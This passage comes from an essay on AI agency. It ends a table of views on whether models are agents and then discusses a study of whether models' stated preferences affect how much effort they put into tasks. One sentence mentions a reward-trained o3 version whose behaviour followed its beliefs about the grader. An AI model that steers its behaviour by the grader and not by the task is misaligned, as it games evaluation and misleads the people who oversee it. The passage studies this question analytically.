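| Several rungs | Different parts and stages do different jobs | Whether the memory and search really guide action | Whether a model and its software are one creature |
| None: cultural technology | People supply the purposes | Whether systems pursue ends that nobody gave them | Whether a tool can also be an agent |
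| None: imitator | Learning comes from people's behaviour, not from consequences | How far later reward training changes what imitation produced | Whether intelligence means what infants do or what engineers do |
| None: no self-maintenance | The system doesn't make or repair itself | Whether a system without this can form stable goals of its own | Whether only living things can be agents |

Experiments can address the factual questions, and researchers have begun to test one of them. When language models are asked to choose between two outcomes, such as different policies or numbers of lives saved, their answers express preferences, which some people take as evidence of a system of values. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports a test of whether these preferences affect what models do. The quality of the models' answers changed when the prompt urged effort, assigned a role or suggested that the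 task was harmful. It did not improve when better answers would bring about an outcome for which the models had stated a preference.

The result doesn't prove that a model had no preference, because it might have doubted that its answer would have any real effect. But we would expect the same result if the stated preferences came from text about what people value and were not connected to any evaluator that chooses the model's actions. The late version of o3, whose behaviour followed its beliefs about the grader, shows that a model trained with reward can have such a connection. Running the effort test on saved copies from before and after reinforcement learning would show whether reward creates the connection only for scores or also for the other things a model claims to want.
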